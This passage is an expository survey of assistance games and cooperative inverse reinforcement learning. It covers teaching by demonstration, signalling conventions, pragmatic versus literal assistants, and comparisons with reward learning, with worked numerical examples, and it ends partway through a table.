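In the office example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could find the human's best response by checking every possibility. For larger problems, they devised an approximation and tested it on a navigation task.

The human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game while the assistant watches. The assistant then takes over steering from a random position. The reward in each cell is a weighted sum of *features*. Each feature is centred on a point on the map, and its strength depends on the distance from that point. Both players know where the centres are, but only the human knows the weights, which make up θ. Each weight is between −1 and 1, so some areas are worth visiting and others are worth avoiding.

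The assistant uses maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that people are likelier to take better paths but don't always take the best one. It adds up the features along the path it saw and looks for weights that would lead a person to collect those totals on average. A human who knows this can work out which totals the assistant would expect from someone with her true weights, and then choose a path that comes close to them. The rule for her path τ is to maximise

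θ · φ(τ) − η · ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) stands for the feature totals along the path and φ_θ for the totals that the assistant would expect given the true θ. The first term is the reward she collects on the way. The second is a penalty for misleading the assistant, and η sets how much it counts. With η = 0, the rule gives an expert demonstration.

In one illustration, the map has two areas of high reward. An expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the assistant learns where the maximum is but little else. An instructive path visits both areas and brings the assistant's estimate much closer to the true reward. The better estimate is useful if the assistant later starts somewhere from which the other area is easier to reach.

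For the main experiment, the team drew 500 random sets of weights and gave both kinds of demonstration for each, on maps with 3 features and with 10. They measured *regret*, which is how much less reward the assistant gets by acting on its estimate than by knowing θ. They also measured the difference between the estimated and true rewards, and the difference between the paths predicted from each. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures, with an F statistic above 962 each time. F compares the difference between the two kinds of demonstration with the random variation in the results, so a value this high makes chance a very unlikely explanation, but it doesn't measure the size of the improvement. On the measures other than regret, the gap was wider with 3 features, which the team took as a sign that fewer features are easier to teach.

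In this experiment, a program played the human, and it knew both the true weights and the assistant's learning method. The result shows that teaching would help someone who could apply the rule, but it does not show whether people teach this way.

A follow-up experiment varied how reliable the assistant expects the human to be, using a parameter λ that works like β in the Boltzmann formula. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value of λ. If λ is 0, the assistant treats every path as random and learns nothing. If λ is very high, it expects a perfect path. Many rewards share the same perfect path, so the human cannot show which one is hers. The office example has the same problem, since an expert makes two staples for every θ below 0.5. An assistant that allows for some error is therefore easier to teach, even when the human makes no errors.

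### Six conventions for the same game

In the office example, two staples mean "make staples". This seems natural, but other meanings would also work. Suppose the assistant makes 90 paperclips after seeing two staples, and 90 staples after seeing two paperclips. A human who knows this and wants staples should make two paperclips. The paperclips are worth little or nothing to her, but the assistant will then make 90 staples.

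With the meanings swapped, making two paperclips brings a total of 90 − 88θ and making two staples brings 2 + 88θ. One of each still brings 51, so she chooses it when θ is between 39/88 and 49/88, or about 0.443 and 0.557. Given this policy, the assistant reads her actions correctly, and neither player can gain by changing alone, so the pair is in equilibrium. Its average total is 68.28, which is worse than the 69.00 from expert demonstrations and the assistant's best response to them, even though that pair is not an equilibrium.

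There are six ways to match the human's three actions with the assistant's three, and each gives an equilibrium. Their averages range from 68.28 to 69.27, so it makes little difference which one the players use.

The result depends heavily on whether the human and the assistant use the same convention. If the human follows the best convention and the assistant follows the swapped one, the average falls to 24.80, less than half of what they would get if the assistant ignored her. This also makes a poor convention hard to leave, because a human who switched to the better one alone would suffer most of that loss until the assistant switched too.

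In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) found the same danger in a related game, where the human has to learn which of several options gives the most reward and uses her actions to tell the assistant which one to try. If she uses her actions purely as a code, the pair can learn as well as possible, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the assistant decodes those actions differently.

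In the office example, the players can reach the best convention without discussing it. If the human starts with expert demonstrations, the assistant's best response is to make staples when she has made staples and paperclips when she has made paperclips. Her best response to that is to teach, and from then on neither player changes strategy. This works because the items she makes have some value of their own, which gives her actions an initial meaning. If she could only press coloured buttons that had no effect except to signal, the players would have no such starting point.

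Researchers who study *emergent communication*, in which software agents learn to signal to each other through training, face this problem in isolation. According to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, most theoretical work in the area treats forming a language as finding an equilibrium. There can be many equilibria, and nothing guarantees that the agents will reach the best one.

### Learning a convention from rewards

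Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask whether two players can learn a good convention by playing many rounds, each with one action and one response. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and θ can change between rounds, as when someone wants pancakes one day and an omelette the next.

An assistant that sees the rewards, unlike the one in the 2016 paper "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", can learn a convention much more easily. If a person presses the red button, gets an omelette and rates it badly, the assistant can try pancakes the next time she presses red, whereas without the rating it could keep serving omelettes indefinitely.

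To measure success, the team defines *assistance regret*. Over T rounds, it is

α × (total reward of the best fixed policy pair) − (total reward the players earned)

where the best pair is the one that would have earned most over those rounds, chosen with hindsight, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the best pair would have earned 800 over 1,000 rounds and the players earned 700. With α = 1, their regret is 100. With α = 0.63, they only have to match 504, and their regret is negative. The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Players who achieve this with α = 0.63 will, in the long run, earn at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned.

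### Choosing what each signal should mean

Even if one planner could choose both the human's and the assistant's policies, there would be far too many pairs to compare. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first note that the planner only has to choose the assistant's policy, since that determines the human's best action for each θ.

The assistant's policy works like a dictionary, with one entry for each human action, such as "red: pancakes". The value of a dictionary for a given θ is the reward from its best entry. Adding entries has diminishing returns. Suppose waffles are worth 1 to a person and pancakes are worth 0.6. Adding "red: waffles" to an empty dictionary raises its value for her by 1. If the dictionary already contains "blue: pancakes", she can get 0.6 by pressing blue, so the new entry adds only 0.4.

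A function is *submodular* if adding an item to a set never helps more than adding it to a subset of that set. Computer scientists have good approximate methods for maximising such functions, and the team adapts one of them. The method first allows fractional dictionaries, in which "red" might be one third pancakes and two thirds waffles. This makes the problem a smooth one that standard algorithms can solve. The method then draws a real dictionary at random, using the fractions as probabilities.

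The method loses value when it rounds. Suppose there are ten buttons, and the fractional dictionary gives each one a weight of one tenth on a dish that a certain person likes. These weights add up to 1, so she is fully satisfied in the smooth problem. If the method rounds each button independently, the chance that at least one gives her that dish is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With more buttons and smaller fractions, this chance falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The method guarantees that the real dictionary keeps at least this share of the value on average.

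This is the same 63% that no efficient algorithm can beat unless RP = NP. The proof of that limit uses a problem called maximum coverage. Suppose a caterer knows 30 menus, each of which suits some of 100 guests, and must choose the five that will satisfy the most guests. In 1998, Uriel Feige showed that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best answer is NP-hard. An assistance game can contain this problem. The guests are the possible values of θ, the menus are the assistant's actions, and the human has five signals. Choosing what the signals should mean is then the same problem as choosing the menus.

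The limit applies to the worst case, so players may usually lose less than 37% of the reward, and small games can still have exact solutions. But it shows that some of the difficulty remains even when the two sides coordinate perfectly, because the human has too few signals for everything she might want and someone has to decide which meanings to leave out.

### A steady human and a quick assistant

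In the actual game, no planner chooses both policies, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the human plan. After each round, her algorithm uses all the values of θ so far to compute a policy pair, and she plays her half of it. The assistant doesn't know the pair and has to discover its half from the rewards.

The assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action. When the human presses red, the assistant takes the action that the "red" learner selects, then updates only that learner with the reward. The assistant only has to know its own actions and observe the rewards they earn, so it doesn't need the reward formula or the possible values of θ.

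The human must not change her convention too often, since each change outdates part of what the assistant has learned. The team proves that the total regret is at most the sum of two main parts. The first is the regret a central planner would have had. The second comes from the assistant having to catch up after each change, and it depends on how often the human switches and how quickly the assistant adapts. The team therefore chooses a planning algorithm that rarely changes its answer. They also reuse the same random numbers every time the algorithm rounds a fractional dictionary, so that an unchanged plan always gives the same convention.

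With these choices, the human switches roughly √T times in T rounds. An assistant that has to follow p conventions in turn loses about √(T · p) compared with one that always knew the current convention. Substituting √T for p gives √(T · √T) = T^(3/4), so regret grows as T^(3/4). At 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000, or 0.1 per round, and at 100 million rounds it is 0.01 per round.

These figures leave out factors that depend on the number of actions, which make the guarantee much weaker in practice. With four actions per player, and taking the unstated constant in the formula as 1, the bound guarantees nothing until the players have played more than a hundred billion rounds. The players could learn much faster than the bound implies, and the team says the bound's dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

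The players can do better if they agree on a code before the game. The code has a random string of human actions that means "new convention" and a way to spell out any assistant policy. To switch conventions, the human plays the string and then spells out the new policy, so the assistant doesn't have to rediscover it by trial and error. In a game of a million rounds with four actions each, the string takes 20 actions and the policy takes 4. The chance that the string ever appears by accident is at most one in a million. Each switch takes only a few dozen rounds, and regret grows roughly as T^(1/2). At 10,000 rounds, that is 0.01 per round before including the same kinds of factors. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, but it is unknown whether players can achieve it without agreeing on a code first.

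### What the guarantees require

Both guarantees assume that the sequence of preferences doesn't depend on what the players do. An opponent who watched the game and chose each θ in response could keep the average shortfall from ever disappearing. Suppose there are three possible wishes and two signals, and the assistant has to guess the wish. A fixed convention can cover two wishes, and the rarest wish comes up in at most a third of the rounds, so the best convention in hindsight is right at least two thirds of the time. But the opponent can always choose a wish that the players will get right with a probability of at most one half. They therefore score at least one sixth of a point per round less than the best convention, however long they play. Real people don't choose their preferences to defeat the assistant, but the guarantees also don't cover someone who goes off pancakes because the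 assistant keeps serving them.

An assistant can sometimes learn without seeing rewards if it reveals its plan first. In the maze game of Kleine Büning and colleagues, the human and the assistant don't need to agree on a code, because the human knows in advance how the assistant will open the doors and only has to choose the best response. After each episode, the assistant keeps every reward function that is consistent with all the responses so far, picks one at random and announces the best policy for it. If the chosen reward function is wrong in a way that matters, the human's response will eventually contradict it.

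Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the assistant's average regret then falls to zero under strict conditions. The human must respond perfectly and choose at random between equally good responses. The assistant must see her whole policy, including what she would have done in situations that never arose. And her behaviour must be able to contradict any reward function that would lead to a bad plan.

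The method of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues requires even more of the human. She has to remember every past θ, solve a large optimisation problem after each round and stick to the result, which is feasible for a program but not for a person. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that biology, training and upbringing limit how people behave. The designer can only decide how the assistant interprets what people do.

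## When the assistant reads actions as deliberate signals

A *literal* assistant treats a human's action as an expert demonstration, while a *pragmatic* assistant assumes that the human chose it partly to inform the assistant. The word "pragmatic" comes from linguistics, where pragmatics is the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. When someone says that some of the eggs are cracked, listeners conclude that the others are fine, because a speaker who had found every egg cracked would have said so.

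### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build up to the pragmatic assistant in four levels. At each level after the first, a player assumes the other is one level below. In their version of the game, the human moves first.

In the formulas, b(θ) is the assistant's belief before she moves, and ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be scaled to add up to 1. Q(a_H, a_R; θ) is the value of a pair of actions, assuming the assistant knows θ from the next step on. Fern and colleagues used the same shortcut for their assistant.

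At level 0, the human acts as if she were alone. If Q_alone is the value of an action to someone working without help, she chooses with probability

P₀(a_H | θ) ∝ exp(β_H · Q_alone(a_H; θ))

The literal assistant is at level 1. It assumes that the human is at level 0 and updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

b₁(θ | a_H) ∝ P₀(a_H | θ) · b(θ)

It then averages the value of each response over this belief, and is likelier to choose a response with a higher average:

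P₁(a_R | a_H) ∝ exp(β_R · Σ b₁(θ | a_H) · Q(a_H, a_R; θ))

The pedagogic human, at level 2, predicts how a literal assistant would respond to each of her actions. She values an action by averaging over those responses, and chooses accordingly:

Q₂(a_H; θ) = Σ P₁(a_R | a_H) · Q(a_H, a_R; θ)

P₂(a_H | θ) ∝ exp(β_H · Q₂(a_H; θ))

The pragmatic assistant, at level 3, assumes that the human is pedagogic:

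b₃(θ | a_H) ∝ P₂(a_H | θ) · b(θ)

It chooses the response with the highest average value under this belief. Only the pragmatic assistant actually acts. The other three players are models it simulates to interpret what a real person has done.

### How people teach by example

This kind of reasoning comes from cognitive science. In 2014, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths published a model of a teacher who chooses examples to influence what a learner believes, and a learner who knows this. Suppose someone wants to teach the concept "even numbers" with three examples. The sets 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are equally likely to come up at random, but a learner who sees 2, 2, 2 would probably think the concept is "the number 2".

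*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) applied the model to demonstrations and tested whether people teach in this way. In one experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner which goal it was. On rounds where the route could make the goal clearer, those showing a partner took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the others.

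In another experiment, the grid had tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. The 58 participants knew which colours were safe. Those only doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while those demonstrating it made detours through the safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. The demonstrators revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others, but earned about as many points.

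When Ho and colleagues gave these routes to a standard IRL algorithm, it learned the rewards better from people who were showing the task, even though it was not designed to assume that anyone was teaching. Human learners can also take the intention to teach into account. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues reported a later experiment in which observers learned more when the demonstrator meant to show the task, and also when the observers believed they were being shown it.

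### The pragmatic–pedagogic equilibrium

The levels could go on forever, with a human who anticipates the pragmatic assistant, an assistant who anticipates her, and so on. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, avoid this by looking for a point at which the human's choices and the assistant's interpretation of them fit each other. In their version, the human sees what the assistant is about to do before she acts. The two conditions are

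P(a_H | θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(b, a_H, a_R; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | θ) · b(θ)

where b′ is the assistant's belief after her action. Here Q includes everything the players will earn later, which depends on b′. The human's choice therefore depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on what she would have chosen for each θ. Fisac and colleagues solve the two conditions together at each step, working backwards from the end of the game.

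In Shafto and colleagues' model, the teacher aims to improve the learner's belief, whereas here the human does so only to get more reward. The solution also assumes that the human can work out what the assistant currently believes. In reality she would have to estimate this from the assistant's behaviour, and the model treats her estimation errors as noise in her choices.

Fisac and colleagues illustrate this with a human who wants soup and an assistant that initially believes she wants salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and toasted bread, but the salad also needs spinach, and the soup requires the assistant to purée the tomatoes. The human does nothing on her second turn. A pragmatic assistant infers that she wants soup, because a pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added spinach, and they finish the soup together. A literal assistant that sees the same actions does not work out what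 she wants.

With four possible recipes, the computed chances of making the right dish were:

| How reliably the human chooses | Expert human, literal assistant | Pedagogic human, pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

Because both players differ between the two columns, the table doesn't separate the effect of the human's teaching from that of the assistant's interpretation. Malik and colleagues tried the mixed pairs in a similar game, also with four recipes. When the human was pedagogic and made no errors, the pair succeeded every time, even with an assistant trained to expect a perfect expert. With a perfect expert as the human, success was 74% for the pragmatic assistant and 70% for the literal one, a small gap given how much the results varied. In that game, nearly all of the benefit came from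 the human's teaching.

### When a literal assistant cannot be told

In other games, the assistant's interpretation decides the outcome. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a human and an assistant take turns placing four blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. The assistant can't infer the shape from her first block, because both shapes start the same way. It places the second block on top, which also fits both. The "wide" shape then needs two more blocks at the side, while the "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

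Suppose the human wants the wide shape, and b is the assistant's belief in it. An expert who wanted the wide shape would always place the next block at the side, while one who wanted the tall shape would do so half the time. When the human places her block at the side, a literal assistant's belief in the wide shape therefore becomes

b₁ = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

If b was 0.2, it is now 0.33. The assistant expects 0.67 points from adding another block at the side and 1.33 from putting one on top, so it puts one on top and completes the tall shape. If the human instead puts her own block on top, the assistant becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and adds the missing block at the side, so the pair builds the wrong shape in both cases.

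This happens whenever b is below 1/3. The formula already assumes that the human never makes a mistake, so trusting her more cannot raise the assistant's belief any further. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling*. In general, suppose there are two goals and the assistant sees an action that is best for both. If an expert has k equally good actions for the true goal and m for the other, the ceiling is m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b)). The block game has k = 1 and m = 2.

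A pragmatic assistant considers why someone who wanted the tall shape would place a block on top or at the side. Both placements are equally good for building it, but they affect a literal assistant differently. With b = 0.2 and β_R = 1, a literal assistant completes the tall shape 88% of the time after seeing a block on top, but only 66% of the time after seeing one at the side. A pedagogic human who wants the tall shape will therefore choose the top, and one who wants the wide shape will choose the side. The pragmatic assistant can then infer the shape from the placement, so when it sees a block at the side, it adds another and completes the wide shape, however unlikely that shape seemed at first.

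The assistant becomes certain only if it assumes the human is perfectly reliable. With b = 0.2 and β_R = 1, after a block at the side it assigns the wide shape a probability of about 31% if β_H = 1, 71% if β_H = 5, and 95% if β_H = 10. The argument also works only if the imagined literal assistant sometimes makes mistakes. If it always chose its best response, it would complete the tall shape after either action, and the human would have no reason to prefer one signal to the other. As the imagined assistant becomes more reliable, the difference between the signals shrinks exponentially for any b below 1/3, so the human has to be increasingly sensitive to it.

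### Games that a single action can settle

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac define a class of games in which this kind of reasoning gives the best possible result. A game is *action-separable* in a given state and for a given belief if it meets two conditions as β_H and β_R grow without limit:

- Every goal has its own signals. An action that is best for a pedagogic human with one goal is never best for a pedagogic human with another.
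- Signalling costs nothing. After any of these actions, the assistant can still respond in a way that earns the two players as much as if it had known the goal from the start.

By their theorem, a perfectly rational pedagogic human and pragmatic assistant are in equilibrium in such a game, and no other pair of policies does better over the whole game. The human's action identifies the goal θ, so the assistant knows it for the rest of the game. Because signalling did not reduce the reward, the players do as well as if the assistant had known θ from the start. Going beyond level 3 would not improve the result.

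Given the value of each pair of actions under each goal, an algorithm can check the two conditions and find the signals in time proportional to |Θ| · |A_H| · |A_R|. With ten goals and four actions per player, that is 160 combinations, compared with about 4.2 million choices per step for the imagined coordinator. But a game of this size could not be action-separable, because four human actions are too few to give each of ten goals its own signal. The office supplies game is not action-separable either, because θ can take infinitely many values and the human has three actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work the games where a signal only narrows down the goal.

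They checked their results by calculating the assistant's beliefs in the block game for many starting beliefs and levels of reliability, without human participants. In *One Step to Alignment*, the undergraduate thesis behind the paper, Lazarski (2026) calls the resulting assistant "corrigible by design", meaning that it responds to correction. In the block game, this holds when the human knows which action to use as the correction.

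### When the human isn't sending a signal

A pragmatic assistant can also see a signal where there is none. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of an assistant that watches someone walk somewhere in order to learn whether it may walk on the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, an expert will use either, while a pedagogic human will walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. A pragmatic assistant that sees someone keep to the pavement therefore concludes that the grass is forbidden, which is too strong a conclusion if the person was just walking. A literal assistant that started at even odds would still give a one-in-three chance that grass is allowed, which is too cautious if the person is pedagogic.

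Milli and Dragan prove that one of these errors is always at least as bad as the other. Writing U for the expected reward of a pair, they show that in any common-payoff game

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(expert, literal) ≥ U(expert, pragmatic)

where each pair names the human first. The proof takes three steps. The pragmatic assistant is the best response to a pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal one cannot help. The pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal assistant as the expert does, because that is how the proof defines her. And the literal assistant is the best response to an expert, so replacing it with a pragmatic one cannot help either. The pedagogic human may make mistakes, as long as she does no worse than the expert would.

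The block game shows how much can be at stake. If the human wants the wide shape with probability 0.2 and nobody makes random errors, the players build the right shape this often:

| | Expert human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal assistant | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic assistant | 60% | 100% |

The literal assistant always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic assistant fails when an expert who wants the tall shape happens to start at the side, which occurs in half of those cases. It does better on average only if more than half of the people it works with are pedagogic. The theorem ranks the four pairs but does not account for how common each kind of human is, so a designer cannot use it alone to choose an assistant.

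### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested a literal and a pragmatic assistant on the routes that real people took in the coloured-tile experiment, comparing how often each assistant's best guess among the eight reward functions was correct. In their model, a pedagogic human earns the usual reward plus a bonus whenever a literal assistant's belief in the true reward function rises. They took the model's settings from earlier work by Ho and colleagues, who had chosen them to match these participants' behaviour.

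As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal assistant did with people who were teaching. The literal assistant also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were teaching, where the pragmatic one should have had the advantage, but this difference was not statistically significant. In simulations where the human followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic assistant did better, so its weaker result with real teachers came from how they differed from the model.

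One difference was that some of the people who were supposed to be teaching didn't behave that way. The pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of them better than the expert model did, while the expert model fit better for 89.7% of those who were just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group that was 70% pedagogic and 30% expert, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal assistant's hardly changed, but the pragmatic assistant was still more accurate. The rest of its shortfall must come from other differences between people and the model, which the study did not identify.

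Giving the pragmatic assistant a better model of people did not help. A mixture of the expert and pedagogic models predicted the teachers' actions far better than either alone, but the assistant's guesses were no more accurate when it used the mixture. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can predict actions well and still be poor at revealing the wishes behind them. A version of their example has nine cooks:

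| | Takes tomatoes | Takes bread | Takes spinach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants soup (3 cooks) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wants salad (6 cooks) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B is the same except that it swaps the figures for salad, so that two thirds of the salad cooks take bread. The observed actions are four times as probable under model A as under model B. But suppose an assistant starts with even odds between soup and salad and sees a cook take bread. Under model A, the odds stay even. Under model B, salad becomes twice as likely as soup, which is correct for this group. Model B is better for inferring what the cooks want because its error happens to cancel the error in the assistant's starting odds.

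### Control and average success

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that an assistant designed to be pragmatic responds more to what people do, "regardless of modeling accuracy". This gives people more control over the outcome and makes the assistant less likely to persist in a confident mistake. They are right about control in the block game, where a human with a pragmatic assistant can always get the shape she wants by choosing the right action. If the assistant is literal and b = 0.2, no action will get her the wide shape.

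This doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan's theorem, which is about the average reward when the human behaves in a particular way. The pragmatic assistant lets an expert who wants the tall shape get it, but she will still get the wrong shape half the time if she doesn't know her choice matters. The paper doesn't test the claim on people who depart from the model, and its proofs don't show that pragmatic assistants give people more control in every assistance game.

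Milli and Dragan's evidence from real people is also limited. It comes from one task, in which participants believed they were teaching another person. They gave a whole demonstration without seeing how the learner responded, so they had no chance to notice a misunderstanding and change their behaviour. Still, the study shows that an assistant can lose the advantage it has in simulation even when its model was fitted to the people it learns from.

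In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, twelve people, ten of whom had a technical background, cooked on a computer with a pragmatic assistant and a literal one. The pragmatic assistant's overall advantage was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). The pragmatic assistant was clearly better with five possible recipes, but no better with fewer. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it.

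The researchers had told the participants which assistant expected to be taught, so the pilot doesn't show how a pragmatic assistant would do with people who don't know it is looking for signals, or whether they would work this out from its mistakes. Many participants said they behaved much the same with both assistants, though. One woman said she always picked the ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes fastest.

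## How the game compares with learning a reward first and acting on it afterwards

In an assistance game, one system learns what a person wants and acts on it at the same time. In *reward learning*, by contrast, one module estimates the reward function from human data, and a second module looks for the policy that earns the most under that estimate. According to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, people working on AI alignment once considered an extreme version of this plan, in which they would run IRL on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward function for human values, then train an AI to maximise it. The post calls this plan very naive and presents the 2016 paper on CIRL as an attempt to fix some of its problems.

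Rohin Shah and colleagues compared the two designs in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Shah said on the podcast TalkRL that his team wanted to explain the advantages of existing assistance models. He thinks these come from putting learning and acting in a single module, which lets the assistant make plans that depend on what it expects to learn later.

### Fixing the human's policy

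Shah and colleagues turn the game into a problem for one agent by fixing the human's policy in advance. Let π_H(a_H | s, θ) be the probability that the human takes action a_H in state s when the reward parameter is θ. If the state includes any question the assistant has just asked, this rule also covers how she answers. For the assistant, the human is now part of the environment, and the probability that the world moves to state s′ is

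P(s′ | s, a_R, θ) = Σ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)

where the sum runs over the human's actions. This is an *assistance POMDP*. The assistant is the only decision-maker, θ is the hidden part of the state, and π_H supplies the probabilities that the assistant needs to update its belief by Bayes' rule.

The imagined coordinator in the 2016 paper also faces a POMDP, but it can have millions of choices at every step because it must also pick a rule for the human. In the assistance POMDP, the only choices are the assistant's own actions.

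However, the designer has to supply the human's policy, π_H, and the solution is only the assistant's best response to it. If π_H describes an expert, the solution is a literal assistant, and if it describes a pedagogic human, the solution is a pragmatic assistant. Solving for the best response does not involve searching for a better convention between the two players.

### Reward learning as a game with two phases

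A passive reward learner takes whatever data it gets, as in standard IRL, where a person demonstrates the whole task and the robot later does it alone. An active one chooses which questions to ask the person. In both cases, the learning module passes its estimate, which can be a probability distribution over reward functions, to an acting module that maximises expected reward under it.

Shah and colleagues show that learning a reward first and acting on it afterwards is equivalent to an assistance problem with two restrictions. The first is that the problem is *communicative*, which *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) restates to mean that the human's choice of action does not affect how the world changes. For example, she can answer questions but can't chop an onion. The second is that the problem has two phases, so the assistant asks or listens in the first and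 acts without further information in the second.

The equivalence holds in both directions. In the second phase, the assistant's belief can no longer change, so its best policy maximizes expected reward under that belief, which is what the acting module of a reward learner would choose. Conversely, any reward-learning problem becomes a game of this kind if the learner's questions count as the assistant's actions and the person's replies as the human's.

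The best assistant without these restrictions does at least as well as the best reward learner, because it could always copy the two-phase plan. This assumes that both have the right model of the human and that she would answer the same questions in both settings. Any advantage must come from mixing learning with acting, or from learning from actions that also change the world.

Alternating between the two modules is not enough. People often suggested this to Shah's team, who called it *interactive reward learning*. For example, a system might spend ten steps learning the reward, ten acting, ten more learning, and so on. But the acting module plans as if no more learning will follow, so its plans don't account for the benefit of leaving a decision open. The learning module has no access to those plans, so it can't work out which questions matter.

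### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an assistant has to make one of two dishes. The right dish is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. It can ask the human which she wants, which costs 1 because it interrupts her. If p is the probability of the likelier dish, then

- making that dish straight away is worth 10p, and
- asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

The assistant should ask when p is below 0.9. At even odds, asking raises the expected reward from 5 to 9. At p = 0.95, asking lowers it from 9.5 to 9. In the opening breakfast example, pancakes were 86% likely after the human reached for the flour, so it would still have been worthwhile for the robot to ask. After she also took the milk, they were 92% likely, and the robot would have done better to start cooking.

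The threshold is lower if the answer is unreliable. Suppose the human is distracted and names the right dish only 80% of the time. When p is below 0.8, an assistant that follows her answer is right 80% of the time, so asking is worth 8 − 1 = 7, which is better than not asking only if p is below 0.7. When p is above 0.8, the assistant would make the likelier dish whatever she said, so asking would be useless even if it carried no penalty.

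An active reward learner also chooses its questions, but many such learners rate a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the reward. By that measure, asking which of four equally likely colours the human would paint her house yields 2 bits of information, while asking which of two equally likely dishes she wants yields only 1. A robot that has to cook dinner would therefore ask about the paint first. On the TalkRL podcast, Shah gave the example of a new household robot that sensibly asks what time its owner likes to eat, then what colour she would paint the house, and then where she would want to hide if aliens invaded from Mars. All three answers reveal something about her reward function. A person wouldn't ask the last question because the situation will probably never arise, but the robot would have to predict the future to know that, and the acting module makes such predictions.

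A reward learner with a forecast could skip the question about aliens, but it would then have no answer if they came. An assistant can wait and ask only if they come. Suppose a situation has a 1% chance of arising, and the assistant would then face the same choice as before, at even odds. Asking in advance lowers reward by 1 and brings an expected gain of 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, for a net loss of 0.95. Asking only if the situation arises brings an expected net gain of 0.01 × (5 − 1) = 0.04. With 200 such situations, asking about all of them in advance would lose 190 on average, while waiting would gain 8.

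### Baking the crust first

Sometimes the human can't answer the robot's questions right away. In one of Shah and colleagues' kitchen examples, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks her which filling she wants and then finishes the pie.

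To calculate the value of this plan, suppose the three fillings are equally likely and the right pie is worth 10 points. Asking a question subtracts 1 point, as does every ten minutes Alice waits after getting home. The crust takes 30 minutes to make, and the rest of the pie takes another 30.

| Plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Guess the filling and have the pie ready | 10/3 ≈ 3.3 |
| Do nothing until Alice is home, then ask and bake | 10 − 1 − 6 = 3 |
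| Make the crust, ask when she is home, then finish | 10 − 1 − 3 = 6 |

The third plan puts a question between two stretches of physical work. A reward learner can't follow this plan because it finishes asking questions before it starts to cook.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* studies a general version of this problem, called a delayed specification assistance game. The assistant can learn nothing about θ before some time t, and then it learns θ completely. Its best policy until then maximises

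E[rewards before t] + γᵗ · E[V_θ(s_t)]

where both averages are over θ, s_t is the state at time t, and V_θ(s_t) is the most that someone who knows θ can still earn from there. The second term measures how well the assistant will be able to serve a range of possible goals. In the pie example, ignoring discounting, a finished crust is worth 7 whichever filling Alice wants, now that the answer arrives for free. A finished apple pie is worth 10 if she wants apple and 0 otherwise, which averages 3.3.

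The same term discourages side effects. A robot that smashes a vase on its way to the oven rules out good outcomes for every θ under which Alice cares about the vase, so the robot has a reason to walk around the vase even if nobody has mentioned it.

### Learning from what people do anyway

The robot can learn from what the human does, without asking her questions. In an interview with TalkRL, Shah described a robot that starts with an obvious job, putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher. When the human starts gathering ingredients for a pie, the robot notices and fetches the mixing bowl and egg beater. A reward learner could watch her bake an entire pie and help the next time, but the assistant helps with the pie she is baking now. To be confident in its guess, the robot has to know enough about kitchens and what people usually want.

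*Training an Interactive Helper* (2019) reports a simple experiment of this kind with two trained programs, a "prime" and a helper. The prime knows which of two classes of object is good to collect, but the helper does not. The prime moves only if the first object to appear is good. The helper then collects the good objects that follow. If the prime stays still, the helper infers that the other class is good.

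| | Prime's actions per episode | Reward (maximum expected: 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Prime alone | 29.48 | 5.99 |
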